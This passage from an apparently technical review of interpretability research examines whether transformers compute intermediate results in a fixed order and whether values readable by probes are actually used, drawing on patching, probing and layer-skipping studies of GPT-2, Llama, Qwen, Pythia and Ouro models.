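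The other group in the layer-7 analysis contained inputs in which "o₁ and o₂" is true. Swaps within this group also succeeded, but this was unsurprising because the answer to all of these inputs is "true", so nearly any swap would leave it correct. The difference between the two groups was more useful to the researchers because it pointed to a variable that their hypothesis had left out.

The third experiment has the same weakness throughout. Li and colleagues looked for the language spoken in a given city, at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, using a version of DAS designed to leave other facts about the city unchanged. On new pairs, IIA was only 14.3%. The procedure found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder on which almost no interventions worked. A classifier predicted which group new cities belonged to with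 90% accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned directions separate a few large languages but do not represent language in general.

However, a swap with no effect would have produced much the same result. Replacing English with English should change nothing, so every pair of English-speaking cities would pass, every pair with different languages would fail, and the procedure would presumably separate the most common languages first. A classifier could learn those groups too. So a grouping can be predictable on new inputs without explaining anything about how the network works.

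The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* presents the problem in its simplest form. Suppose a model has two inputs, but we consider only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they are always equal. The output clearly comes from the first input, and the second is irrelevant. The post argues that causal abstraction can't show which input matters, because no permitted swap changes one without the other. One suggestion in the discussion is to write the condition "the inputs are equal" into the algorithm. The objection there is that the algorithm would then predict correctly but still wouldn't be a good explanation. The same applies to any group of inputs that a procedure selects because an algorithm works on it. As the group gets narrower, more algorithms fit it equally well.

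For the GPT-2 addition network, a few more measurements would help to settle whether the groups at layer 7 are real. One could form the groups from 800 of the 1,000 prompts and check whether a simple rule about the digits predicts which group each of the other 200 belongs to. One could also score only the swaps that should change the answer. The most direct test of whether each prompt finishes the first addition in a single layer would follow the same prompts through layers 5 to 10. If it does, the prompt's swaps for X and for Y should stop working at that layer and not recover, while its swaps for X + Y continue to work. If instead the wrong answers move gradually towards the base prompt's own answer on every prompt, the step is not discrete, however the prompts are grouped.

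## Whether later steps wait for earlier ones

GPT-2 seems to build the sum of the first two numbers over several layers, but it might still finish that sum before adding the third, as the assumption of fixed order requires. Problems with many steps test this assumption best, because a network can use many fewer layers on them by working out of order.

### Combining operations in pairs

Suppose a network has to add 7, 2, 5, 1, 8, 3, 6 and 4. Starting from zero and adding one number at a time takes eight stages, with running totals of 7, 9, 14, 15, 23, 26, 32 and 36. The network could instead add neighbours in pairs to get 9, 6, 11 and 10, add those in pairs to get 15 and 21, and add those two to get 36. This takes three stages, because all the additions within a stage happen at once. A thousand numbers would take a thousand stages one at a time but only ten in pairs.

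Both methods give 36, but the pairwise one never computes 14, 23, 26 or 32. By the end of its second stage, a researcher using swaps would find nothing in the network that behaves like any of these totals, even though the network adds perfectly. The pairwise method is also ordered, since each stage needs the one before, but it adds 8 and 3 at the same time as 7 and 2, while the step-by-step hypothesis adds 8 only after reaching a total of 15.

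Pairing works for any operation where the grouping doesn't matter, such as combining shuffles of three cups. "Swap the left two, then swap the right two" has the same effect as a single shuffle, and one can work out which shuffle without knowing where the cups started. The intermediate results here are rules for turning one arrangement of the cups into another, which a hypothesis about successive arrangements doesn't include.

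### Shortcuts in trained networks

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this for machines with a finite set of states, where each input moves the machine to a new state:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after input $\sigma_t$, and δ is the rule that gives the next state. The formula describes a strict sequence, and a transformer could follow it with one layer per input. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of inputs. They proved that a shortcut based on pairing always exists, and that its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The network has to be wider, with vectors that grow in proportion to the machine's number of states, Q, and MLPs that grow in proportion to Q².

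Many machines have even shorter shortcuts. To tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, a single attention layer can add up all the ones at once, and the MLP can then check whether the count is odd, so the network never computes a running answer for the part of the string read so far.

Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions by training networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% right on new sequences. None of these networks had enough layers to process one input per layer. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) reports a more mixed result for machines with numerical weights. With 64 inputs, training found an approximate solution for more than half of these machines, but the smallest number of layers that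 worked did not always match the six that pairing predicts.

High accuracy in few layers doesn't show which shortcut a network uses, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that their networks use the ones in their proofs. The mistakes on the odd-or-even task are a clue. Accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% in the training data, even with sequences of the same length. This change should not affect a network that keeps a running "odd" or "even", but a network that counts the 1s first would get totals that were rare in training.

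Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside the networks for more direct evidence. They trained language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, and the models had to give the arrangement after every shuffle. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers. Before looking at the results, one can work out how many of the 100 arrangements a probe should be able to read at each layer:

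| Layer | One shuffle per layer | Combining in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 32% |
| 7 | 7% | 100% |

The measured accuracy rose roughly exponentially, as expected if the network combines shuffles in pairs. A patching experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers changed the first shuffle in a sequence and then, at one layer, restored the original activity from the first position up to some later one. The shortest restored stretch that brings back the original answer shows how far the effect of the first shuffle has spread by that layer. This distance should grow by one position per layer if the network works step by step, and double with each layer if it works in pairs. In the trained models, it grew exponentially.

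The patching matters because every running arrangement is also an output in this task, so a probe will find each one at its own position even if the network doesn't compute it from the one before. In the pairwise method, the network computes the arrangement after eight shuffles from the arrangement after four and the combined effect of the last four. It also works out the arrangement after seven, but doesn't use it to get the arrangement after eight.

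Some of the models began with a step that is not in the simple version of either algorithm. Any shuffle is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of two-object swaps, and these models worked out in their early layers whether the final arrangement was odd or even. This rules out half of the possible arrangements before the network has combined the shuffles. Later layers then worked out the rest of the answer by combining the shuffles in pairs. When Li and colleagues patched the middle layers, the models specifically mistook odd arrangements for even ones or the reverse, which shows that they use the early result. This contradicts a fixed order of steps, because the models have a partial answer to the whole problem before they complete the intermediate steps. Which of the two methods a model learned could depend solely on the order of its training data.

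Li and colleagues warn that a network must show these patterns if it uses one of the algorithms, but that it could also show them for other reasons. The task also limits what the experiments can show about order, because a 12-layer network cannot apply 100 shuffles at one per layer. Training for accuracy had therefore already ruled out the step-by-step method on long sequences. The experiments show that transformers can learn to work out of order when they have too few layers to work in order, but they are weaker evidence about networks that have enough layers.

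### Following a chain of facts

Links between facts can also combine in parallel. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) used prompts that list pairs of numbers in any order, such as "2 3", "1 2" and "3 4", and end with a starting number. Following three links from 1 leads to 4. If each layer after the first followed one link, a network with L layers could follow L − 1 links.

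Tian and colleagues worked out how many links it could follow if every position gathered information at the same time. They assumed that in the first layer, the second number of each pair receives the first. In every later layer, a position takes over everything held at any earlier position that shares a number with it. No position forgets anything, and the vectors are wide enough to hold it all. Under these rules the maximum number of steps S satisfies

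$$2^{L-1} - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2},$$

provided the chain is long enough, and where S falls in this range depends on the order of the pairs. The limits therefore grow like $2^{L-1}$ and $3^{L-1}$:

| Layers | One link per layer | Parallel, lower bound | Parallel, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 40 |

The doubling has the same cause as in addition. After the first layer, each pair is one link. In the second layer, neighbouring links join into stretches of two, while the last token, where the answer appears, finds the first link. In the third layer, the last token picks up a stretch of two and so has followed three links. The upper bound applies when the pairs are in a favourable order, so that a position can join its own link with both the one before it and the one after it in the chain, which triples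 the length of the stretches.

These bounds describe what information could reach the last token, and a trained network might not achieve them. In the experiments, a three-layer network solved three-step problems perfectly, one more step than the one-link-per-layer method allows. It got 46.1% of four-step problems right. The theory predicts success on four-step problems only when the third link appears in the prompt after both the second and the fourth, so that its position can collect them. Accuracy was about 90% on those prompts and about 20% on the others. If the pairs are in random order, a third of prompts meet the condition, so overall accuracy would be 43%, close to the measured figure.

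After two layers, the network has followed only the first link at the last token. Elsewhere in the prompt, it has already joined the second, third and fourth links, before computing whether the chain from the starting number reaches them. This is good evidence against a fixed order in this network.

Tian and colleagues also describe an earlier result by Sanford and colleagues, who built a transformer that follows k links with about $\log_2 k + 2$ layers. Sanford and colleagues showed, under an unproved assumption about parallel computing, that the number of layers can't grow much more slowly than this.

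### Depth and difficulty in Llama and Qwen

The networks discussed so far learned a single artificial task. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether large general-purpose models build on their own intermediate results. Because a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, a model that splits a problem into steps and combines them should use late layers more for harder problems and carry out later steps in later layers. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, but also on other Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 family.

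They first skipped one layer at a time. Skipping layer s means removing what it adds to the residual stream and letting the later layers run on the result. The effect on a later layer l is the relative change in what that layer adds,

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the residual stream in the normal run and $\bar h$ is the same stream after the skip. Layers in the first half of the model had large effects on later layers, and layers in the second half had much smaller ones. When the researchers skipped a second-half layer at early tokens only, the computation at subsequent tokens barely changed. Those layers still mattered for the token the model was about to produce. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token and doesn't compute results for later use.

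To compare easy and hard problems, they summarised each model's behaviour in a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer l on subsequent tokens. This is an average layer number, so it rises if late layers become more important. It did not rise with the difficulty of competition problems from the MATH dataset, or with the number of facts that a question from the MQuAKE dataset requires the model to combine.

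A third test, residual erasure, replaces a token's vector at one layer with an average vector, which removes whatever is specific to that token, and measures how much the answer changes. If a model adds from left to right in a problem like "2+3+4+1=", the "1" should matter until a later layer than the "2". In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and then stopped mattering. The Qwen models used more of their layers, but again about the same number for every operand. Csordás and colleagues call the result for two-fact questions "somewhat less clear", although the second half of the model again showed no sign of useful computation.

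Finally, they compared two models of different depth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B, by training linear maps to predict the activity in each layer of the larger model from each layer of the smaller one. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through both models. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar computations over more layers rather than use the extra layers for extra steps. This conclusion rests on one pair of models.

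The samples in the other experiments are small too. Csordás and colleagues used ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset by default, and twenty examples for each difficulty level or number of facts. Much of the analysis takes the largest effect over tokens and prompts, so a single unusual token can determine a value. Qwen 3 32B does not fit the pattern, because its early layers seemed to work independently of each other until around layer 40, where the model began to combine information from different tokens.

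The depth score could also stay flat even if the model does some extra computation. With pairing, going from two steps to four adds only one stage, and one more stage among the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B might be too small a change to see in twenty examples. A model also won't use more layers for a hard question if it fails to work out the answer internally.

Residual erasure shows when other positions last read an operand, which may be well before the model finishes computing with it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B adds the month and the offset at the last token in layer 18 and converts the sum later. Erasing the word for the month after layer 18 should make little difference, even though the conversion has not happened yet. The erasure results are therefore fairly good evidence that the models do not read operands one after another, but weaker evidence about the order of steps once the operands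 have been brought together.

### Skipping and swapping whole layers

According to Csordás and colleagues, Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers, except at the beginning and end of the network. Sun and colleagues also skipped and reordered layers, and found that models were robust on most tasks. Mathematical tasks such as GSM8K were an exception in all of these studies. Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a network's layers with little effect on a general knowledge test, but with a larger effect on mathematics.

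It might seem that a model can't be working in steps if someone can change the order of its layers. A short calculation shows why this doesn't follow. If x is the residual stream and two neighbouring layers add f and g, the normal order gives $x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$ and the reverse order gives $x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$. For small additions, the difference is approximately

$$g'(x)\,f(x) - f'(x)\,g(x),$$

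where $g'(x)$ and $f'(x)$ describe how strongly each layer responds to a change in its input. This is small whenever both layers add little compared with what is already there. If one step of a computation takes ten layers and the next step takes another ten, swapping two neighbours will usually leave both steps in the right order. Tolerance of a swap is evidence that those two layers don't depend much on each other for the tasks tested, and many of those tasks may need only one step.

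The mathematical exception fits the idea that arithmetic builds results on earlier results. But swapping layers also gives each one an input unlike any it received in training, and the resulting errors may do more harm on tasks that need exact answers. Csordás and colleagues chose mathematics for their tests because of this exception, but found no sign of deeper computation for harder problems.

### Looking up one link per layer

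The clearest evidence for fixed order comes from models that learn facts and then answer questions that combine them. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The questions chained two, three or four relations, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", and the models had to answer without writing down the people in between. In the larger dataset, with 500 people and 20 relations, the models needed 20,000 training examples to learn two-relation questions and 2 million to learn four-relation questions.

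Yao and colleagues studied a model that had learned the four-link questions perfectly. Probes could consistently read all the people in the chain only at the last token before the answer, so the researchers patched the activity at that token. For each question, they took the patch from another question whose chain differed in only one person. Suppose the original chain runs through Robert, Lisa, Adam and Emma, and the other through Chad, Lisa, Adam and Emma. If the model has retrieved Robert but not yet Lisa, the patch makes it look up the next person from Chad instead, and the probability of the right answer falls. Once the model has moved on to Lisa, the patch has no effect because Lisa is in both chains.

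Changing the first person had its strongest effect in the first layer and little effect after that. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered later still. This pattern fits a fixed order. It is much stronger evidence than the probes alone would give, because it shows the model uses each person for a limited stretch of layers, in the expected sequence. But the effects are averages over 3,000 questions, so they don't show whether each lookup finishes before the next begins. A mild overlap, as in McClelland's cascade model, would produce much the same averages.

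Removing layers points the same way. With amounts of training that were enough for the 12-layer model, smaller networks reached these accuracies on the dataset with 250 people:

| Question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two links | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three links | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four links | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To get above 90%, the networks needed about one more layer for each extra link. Yao and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, and a shallow network might do better with more training. They also prove that, if the attention pattern doesn't depend on who the question is about, some sets of relations require at least

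$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers, where k is the number of links, p the number of bits of precision, d the width and H the number of attention heads. The bound supports the idea that depth must eventually grow in proportion to k, but it doesn't explain the table. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, $8pdH$ is about 1.2 million, so the bound would allow a single layer to follow four links.

Pretrained models also show some order on two-step problems, such as Llama's month calculations and the two-fact questions in *Hopping Too Late*. Yao and colleagues say their layer-by-layer lookup extends such two-step results to longer chains.

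Csordás and colleagues also found more order in models they trained from scratch. They trained a standard transformer and MoEUT, which applies the same layers repeatedly, on arithmetic problems. In all the models, later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was larger in MoEUT, and larger still when training did not require the model to predict the question's text, which is mostly unpredictable. This evidence is thin because it comes from four examples that the researchers inspected by hand, and every model got one of them wrong. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem made little difference beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer.

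### Why some networks work in order and others don't

One likely reason is how hard it is to combine two steps before their input is known. Three cups can be shuffled in only six ways and five cups in 120, so a network can easily represent the combined effect of two shuffles. "The teacher of the instructor of" is much harder to represent without a starting person. In the larger dataset of Yao and colleagues, it assigns one of 100 people to each of 100 others, with no pattern to exploit, and there are 400 such pairs of relations. A network that starts from Jennifer and looks up one person at a time needs only the individual facts. In the task Tian and colleagues used, the facts are in the prompt and each links two particular numbers, so joining two of them early is easy.

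Whether a network can take steps one at a time also depends on how many layers it has. Yao and colleagues gave their main model 12 layers for at most four links, which was enough to follow the links one by one. The networks that composed 100 shuffles had too few layers to work through them that way.

Pretrained models face a further difficulty, which depends on where they store facts. If a model identifies the first person in layer 20 but stores the second fact in the MLP of layer 10, it identifies that person too late to use the fact. To answer chained questions in order, it would need many of its facts at several depths. The artificial dataset avoids this problem because Yao and colleagues divided the people into five groups, and every question moved up one group per link. The second link always started from the same 100 people, so the model needed those facts at only one depth. In ordinary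 text, the same fact can come first in one question and second in another. A design such as MoEUT avoids the problem by reusing its layers, which makes the same stored facts available at every depth. This is consistent with MoEUT's greater use of late layers, although four examples can't establish the cause.

Yao and colleagues tested for particular people at the token where the model works out the answer, whereas the depth score of Csordás and colleagues counts only effects on later tokens. The depth score would therefore largely miss a chain of lookups that happens entirely at that token. The two measures could be compared directly by applying the depth score to the four-link model, where patching has already shown the order of the lookups.

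## Intermediate values that are present but not used

Yao and colleagues could tell that their model uses each person in a chain of facts because changing that person changed the answer. Probes alone could not have shown this, since a probe can detect a value that no later layer uses. The difference between detecting a value and showing that the model uses it matters most for the sole-route assumption, under which the inputs behind an intermediate value affect the answer only through that value.

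A linear probe can also read a + b from a state that only holds a and b separately, because the probe can do the addition itself. It can't divide one input by another in this way, but a study from May 2026 shows that it still isn't safe to treat a readable quotient as a step the network has carried out.

### Finding one digit of a number

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. Counting positions from 0 on the right, the digit at position D is

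$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

With N = 347, B = 10 and D = 1, the formula gives these steps:

1. Raise B to the power D, which gives 10.
2. Divide N by the result, which gives 34.7.
3. Round down to 34.
4. Take the remainder after dividing by B, which is 4.

In base 10 a person could just look at the 4 in 347, but in base 7 that number is written 1004, and most people would need the formula.

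The networks had 10 layers. Each prompt gave N (up to 999), B (from 2 to 30) and D, then a marker. After the marker, the network produced its answer as two decimal digits, here "04". Three networks with different random starts averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data. In the prompts used for the analysis, D comes last, so all three inputs are available at its position, which makes it a natural place for the first three steps.

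Linear probes seemed to find the whole algorithm. The table gives R², the share of a quantity's variation that a probe predicts. Layers are counted from 0. The last column gives R² for a regression on the raw values of N, B and D.

| Quantity | Best location | R² of the probe | R² from raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | the D digit, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | the D digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
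| $N/B^D$ rounded down | the D digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities even become readable in the right order. However, Darade and Thorat also probed the same networks before training, and the intermediate quantities were already substantially readable, in some cases almost as readable as after training. Training closed at most 33% of the remaining gap for the quotient, compared with 98% for $B^D$ and 89% for the answer.

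The probes may have succeeded partly because they had so few cases to handle. The probing data contained only ten bases, which makes roughly 40 to 60 different pairs of B and D, and the same pairs could appear in both the training and test data. Even a random layer gives each pair its own pattern of activity, so a probe that reads 384 numbers can learn the right value of $B^D$ for each pattern without the network having computed any powers. The regression on raw inputs has only three numbers, so it can't do the same, and its low score doesn't show that the network computed $B^D$.

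The researchers first blocked attention from the output positions to the D digit at chosen layers and left all other attention unchanged. They wanted to find out what information those positions get from the digit.

| Layers with attention to the D digit blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| all | 32.06% |

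Most of what matters therefore passes through attention in layer 1, which reads the state at the D digit after layer 0. The quotient is easiest to read at a later point. But ablation can't show what information the output positions lost, because $B^D$ is already perfectly readable in the state layer 1 reads.

Patching can test whether a network uses an intermediate value. An attention head takes two vectors, a key and a value, from each position it reads. The key determines how much attention the position gets, and the value is the content the head copies. Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values of the D digit with those from a donor prompt, but only where the output positions read them. The residual stream at the D digit did not change. If the output positions were reading a quotient from the D digit, a donor with a different N, B or D should change the answer. In the example below,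 the original prompt is 347 in base 10 with D = 1, so the original answer is 4. The percentages are averages over the three networks.

| Donor prompt | Rounded quotient | Answer if the outputs read the quotient | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 582, B = 10, D = 1 | 58 | 8 | original answer in 100% of cases |
| N = 347, B = 8, D = 1 | 43 | 3 | original answer in 100% of cases |
| N = 347, B = 10, D = 0 | 347 | 7 | donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

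So the output positions get from the D digit which position to report, and nothing about N or B that affects the answer. This rules out $B^D$ as well as the quotient, because a donor with a different base has a different $B^D$. Patching layer 1 alone gave the donor's answer in 68% of cases when only D differed, so other layers carry some of the same information. The rate varied across networks (81%, 79% and 43%).

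N and B could still have been combined somewhere else before reaching the output. To check, Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output positions and kept an attention connection only if removing it lowered accuracy noticeably. The circuit they found reached 93.4% accuracy with about 28% of the possible connections between positions. In it, the digits of N go directly to the output positions, and D and the last digit of B each go there separately. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three. The researchers repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds per network and found no stable place in the prompt where the three inputs combine, which they do only at the output positions.

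The sole-route assumption is therefore false for a quotient located at the D digit, because N and B reach the answer by paths that bypass that digit. As Darade and Thorat say, the study doesn't rule out that the network computes a quotient somewhere. They did not analyze the computation at the output positions, where the network could still divide, round and take a remainder. The set of connections found by the search is nearly sufficient, but other sets may be too. The six points of accuracy lost show that connections outside this set matter for some prompts.

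Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, which could explain why a trained network refines a quotient it doesn't use. If training shapes an MLP to combine N, B and D at the output positions, the same MLP will also combine whatever it receives at the D digit, whether or not the network uses the result.

### What an ineffective patch rules out

When a probe can read a value but patching it has no effect, the tested route does not carry that value to the output. The network could still use the same value at another position, in an earlier layer, or through directions that the patch did not change.

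*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B on prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model never writes the country. From layer 12 on, a simple classifier could identify the country from the state at the prompt's last token 92% to 100% of the time. Yet replacing that entire state with one from a prompt about another country almost never changed the answer, at any tested layer up to 20. At the last token of the city's name, however, replacing only the directions for the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. Replacing the whole state there did so in 85%, and replacing random directions had no effect. A researcher who tested only the prompt's last token might miss this and conclude that the model goes from city to capital without using the country.

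A value can also be readable in layers where patching it has no effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that was trained to count black shapes and collects information about the whole image in a summary token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that patching is ineffective in the middle layers because attention is still writing to the token. The tokens for the shapes themselves showed the opposite pattern. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly readable from them, yet patching one could change the answer from 1 to 2. Patching them no longer had any effect by the final layers, where a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy. Choosing where to patch by probe accuracy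 would have missed the layers where patching changed the answer.

Whether a network appears to use an intermediate value can depend on the choice of intervention. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets such as "([{}])" in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions that encoded this depth from the residual stream made almost no difference. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. Interventions on the vectors that determine where attention goes then showed that depth and distance information helps the network find the matching bracket. The network therefore probably used the depth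 directions, even though it didn't need them in the residual stream.

### Probes that do the calculation themselves

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reports that, on three-digit additions, probes on the last layers of Gemma 2 2B could read the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, although the model got half of the problems wrong. This was surprising, so the researchers had to check whether the probes were doing the arithmetic themselves.

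The control was an early layer, layer 5, where probes with one hidden layer could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If such a probe could add the numbers itself, it should have found the sum there too. It found the sum only in much deeper layers, so the model had apparently done at least some of the addition in between.

This is reasonable evidence against the simplest version of the worry. So is the small training set, since learning to add from only about 560 examples is harder than learning to read a digit. But the probe could still do part of the calculation. The later layers might rearrange the two numbers into a form that is easier to add, and the probe could then complete the addition. Sun and colleagues themselves think the probes refine "partial, noisy information about the result".

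Other controls address different ways in which a probe can succeed for the wrong reason:

- *Unrelated labels.* Researchers train the same probe on a control task whose labels have nothing to do with the quantity of interest, then subtract its score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that without this step, the colour of an object would have counted as readable in all six models tested, when it wasn't.
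- *The given input.* In a test where models predict the output of short programs, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that probes at the answer position read the program's input at 13 to 16 times the chance rate, but its output at only 3 to 5 times. A probe can do well above chance on a computed value and still be reading mostly what was in the prompt.
- *The next mention.* When a model writes out its reasoning, a probe may detect an answer because the model is about to mention it as a candidate. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends training a second probe to predict the next mention at the same position, and checking that the result for the final answer survives.

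### Separating computed values from copies

Shalev Merin developed a stricter set of tests for word problems such as this one: Maya has 30 stickers, a friend gives her 30 more, and she uses 13. The answer is a + b − c = 47. The model never writes the intermediate value a + b = 60, so the question is whether it forms that value on the way. The main subject was Ouro-1.4B, a looped model that runs the same stack of layers up to four times.

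The tests start from minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Shalev Merin took a question, made ten copies that differ only in the last digit of one number, and subtracted the average state of the ten from each copy's state. What remains can only come from that digit. A probe on this remainder at the last token of the prompt identified the digit 92% to 97% of the time in Ouro-1.4B, on kinds of question that were not in its training data. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, was correct 15% to 23% of the time, where chance is 10%. Even with over 5,000 training questions, it reached only 36%.

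The digit was present even though the probe failed to find it, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a value is absent. Minimal pairs also revealed traces of tokens that could not affect the answer, such as the colour of benches in an irrelevant sentence. If every input leaves a trace at the end of the prompt, a successful probe for a + b may be combining the traces of a and b itself rather than detecting a sum the network computed.

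The copy ceiling measures how well a probe could do from such traces alone. One trains the same probe on a plain list of the input digits instead of the model's activity, and only accuracy above that level counts. For this to work, the target has to be something a linear probe can't get from separate copies, so Shalev Merin used remainders, such as a + b after dividing by 5. The case of odd and even shows why remainders are suitable. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the probe decide whether a + b is even. From separate copies it can compute only a score f(a) + g(b), and it says "even" when the score is above some threshold t. To be right every time it needs

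$$f(0)+g(0) > t, \quad f(1)+g(1) > t, \quad f(0)+g(1) \le t, \quad f(1)+g(0) \le t.$$

The first two scores add up to more than 2t, and the last two to at most 2t. But both pairs have the same total, f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), so no such probe exists.

In Ouro-1.4B, a + b was readable at about 0.21 above its copy ceiling after the fourth loop, when the model has the "4" of "47" and is about to write the "7". It was not readable above the ceiling before the answer began. The excess means the model has combined a and b somehow, but not necessarily by adding them, because a general mixture of two digits makes many combinations readable at once.

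Shalev Merin wrote pairs of problems that differ in the operation, to distinguish addition from mixing. In one version the friend gives Maya b stickers, and in the other the friend takes b away, so the first step is a − b. If the model carries out the step, the readable quantity should change with the wording.

| Problem | a + b above its ceiling | a − b above its ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The friend gives b | 0.21 | 0.08 |
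| The friend takes b | 0.08 | 0.27 |

This result is less convincing than it looks. The correct operation has an average advantage of 0.157, but artificial states that contained only copies, the answer and a generic mixture reached 0.14. The test also failed on a case with a known answer. Qwen2.5-7B must have a sum one token before writing it, but the test didn't detect the sum there, because even random functions of the two digits were 99% to 100% readable at that point.

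A revised version of the test compares how much of the variation in the model's state each quantity explains, after removing the copies and the answer. The revised test passed two new checks of this kind, and Ouro-1.4B narrowly passed the test. On addition problems, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and a − b explained 0.4%. On subtraction problems, a + b explained 0.1% and a − b explained 0.8%. For comparison, a value that a model is about to write explained 11% to 15%.

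Even this can't show that the model computed a + b first. In the example, 60 is also the answer plus c (47 + 13), so a model that found 47 by some other method and still held a copy of 13 would give the same results. In small networks trained from scratch, the revised test also gave a positive result at positions where nothing used the value, so a positive result is evidence that the value is present but not that it has an effect.

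### Patching the sum in Ouro-1.4B

Shalev Merin took pairs of addition problems with the same c but different sums, and replaced part of the model's state just before the last digit of the answer. After the third loop, replacing the directions for the answer made the model write the other problem's digit in 90% of pairs. Replacing the directions for a + b did so in 1.7% of pairs, compared with 3.2% for a − b, which isn't needed to solve these problems.

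The value a + b counted as not used under the rule fixed before the experiment. Shalev Merin now calls its use at this position unresolved. The answer is already easy to read by the end of the third loop, and an intact answer could override a changed a + b even if the model had used a + b to produce it. Patching earlier doesn't help on its own, because after a patch at the end of the first loop, the later loops restored even the answer, and the digit changed in only 0.9% of pairs. Holding the replacement in place through the first three loops prevented this and changed the digit in 91% of pairs for the answer and about 4% for a + b.

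The comparison with a − b is also a poor one, because in small networks that certainly use an intermediate value, replacing the directions for the opposite operation changed the answer about as often as replacing the directions for the value they use. Random directions are a better baseline, and replacing them changed the digit in only 0.1% to 0.3% of pairs in Ouro-1.4B. Both 1.7% and 4% are above that, so a small effect is possible. There is good evidence that directions for a + b are not the main thing determining the last digit at this position, but the evidence on whether they contribute at all is weak.

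The model might instead store a running total at the end of the sentence that introduces b. Replacing the whole state at every token after b in that sentence changed the answer in 0.1% of pairs, while replacing b's own token changed it in 91%. The model takes b from the number's token and doesn't rely on a total stored at the end of the sentence.

### Sub-answers in Qwen2.5-7B

The same question arises for models without loops. Kudo and colleagues had concluded that language models work out sub-answers while writing their reasoning, not before. Shalev Merin retested this on problems such as "a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 2", where b = 6 is the sub-answer and a = 7 is the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, a standard probe read b at the last token of the question with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. Replacing the whole state at that token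 had no effect on the answer.

Patching only the directions for b is risky here because they overlap with the directions for copies of the inputs. When the overlap was kept, these patches changed the answer in 28% to 35% of pairs, which suggests that the model uses b. Removing the directions for the copied digit and the answer reduced this to between 1% and 3%, but it also left only 35% to 54% of the directions for b. In small networks known to use such a value, a similarly reduced patch detected it in only three out of five cases, so the low figure isn't good evidence that b is unused.

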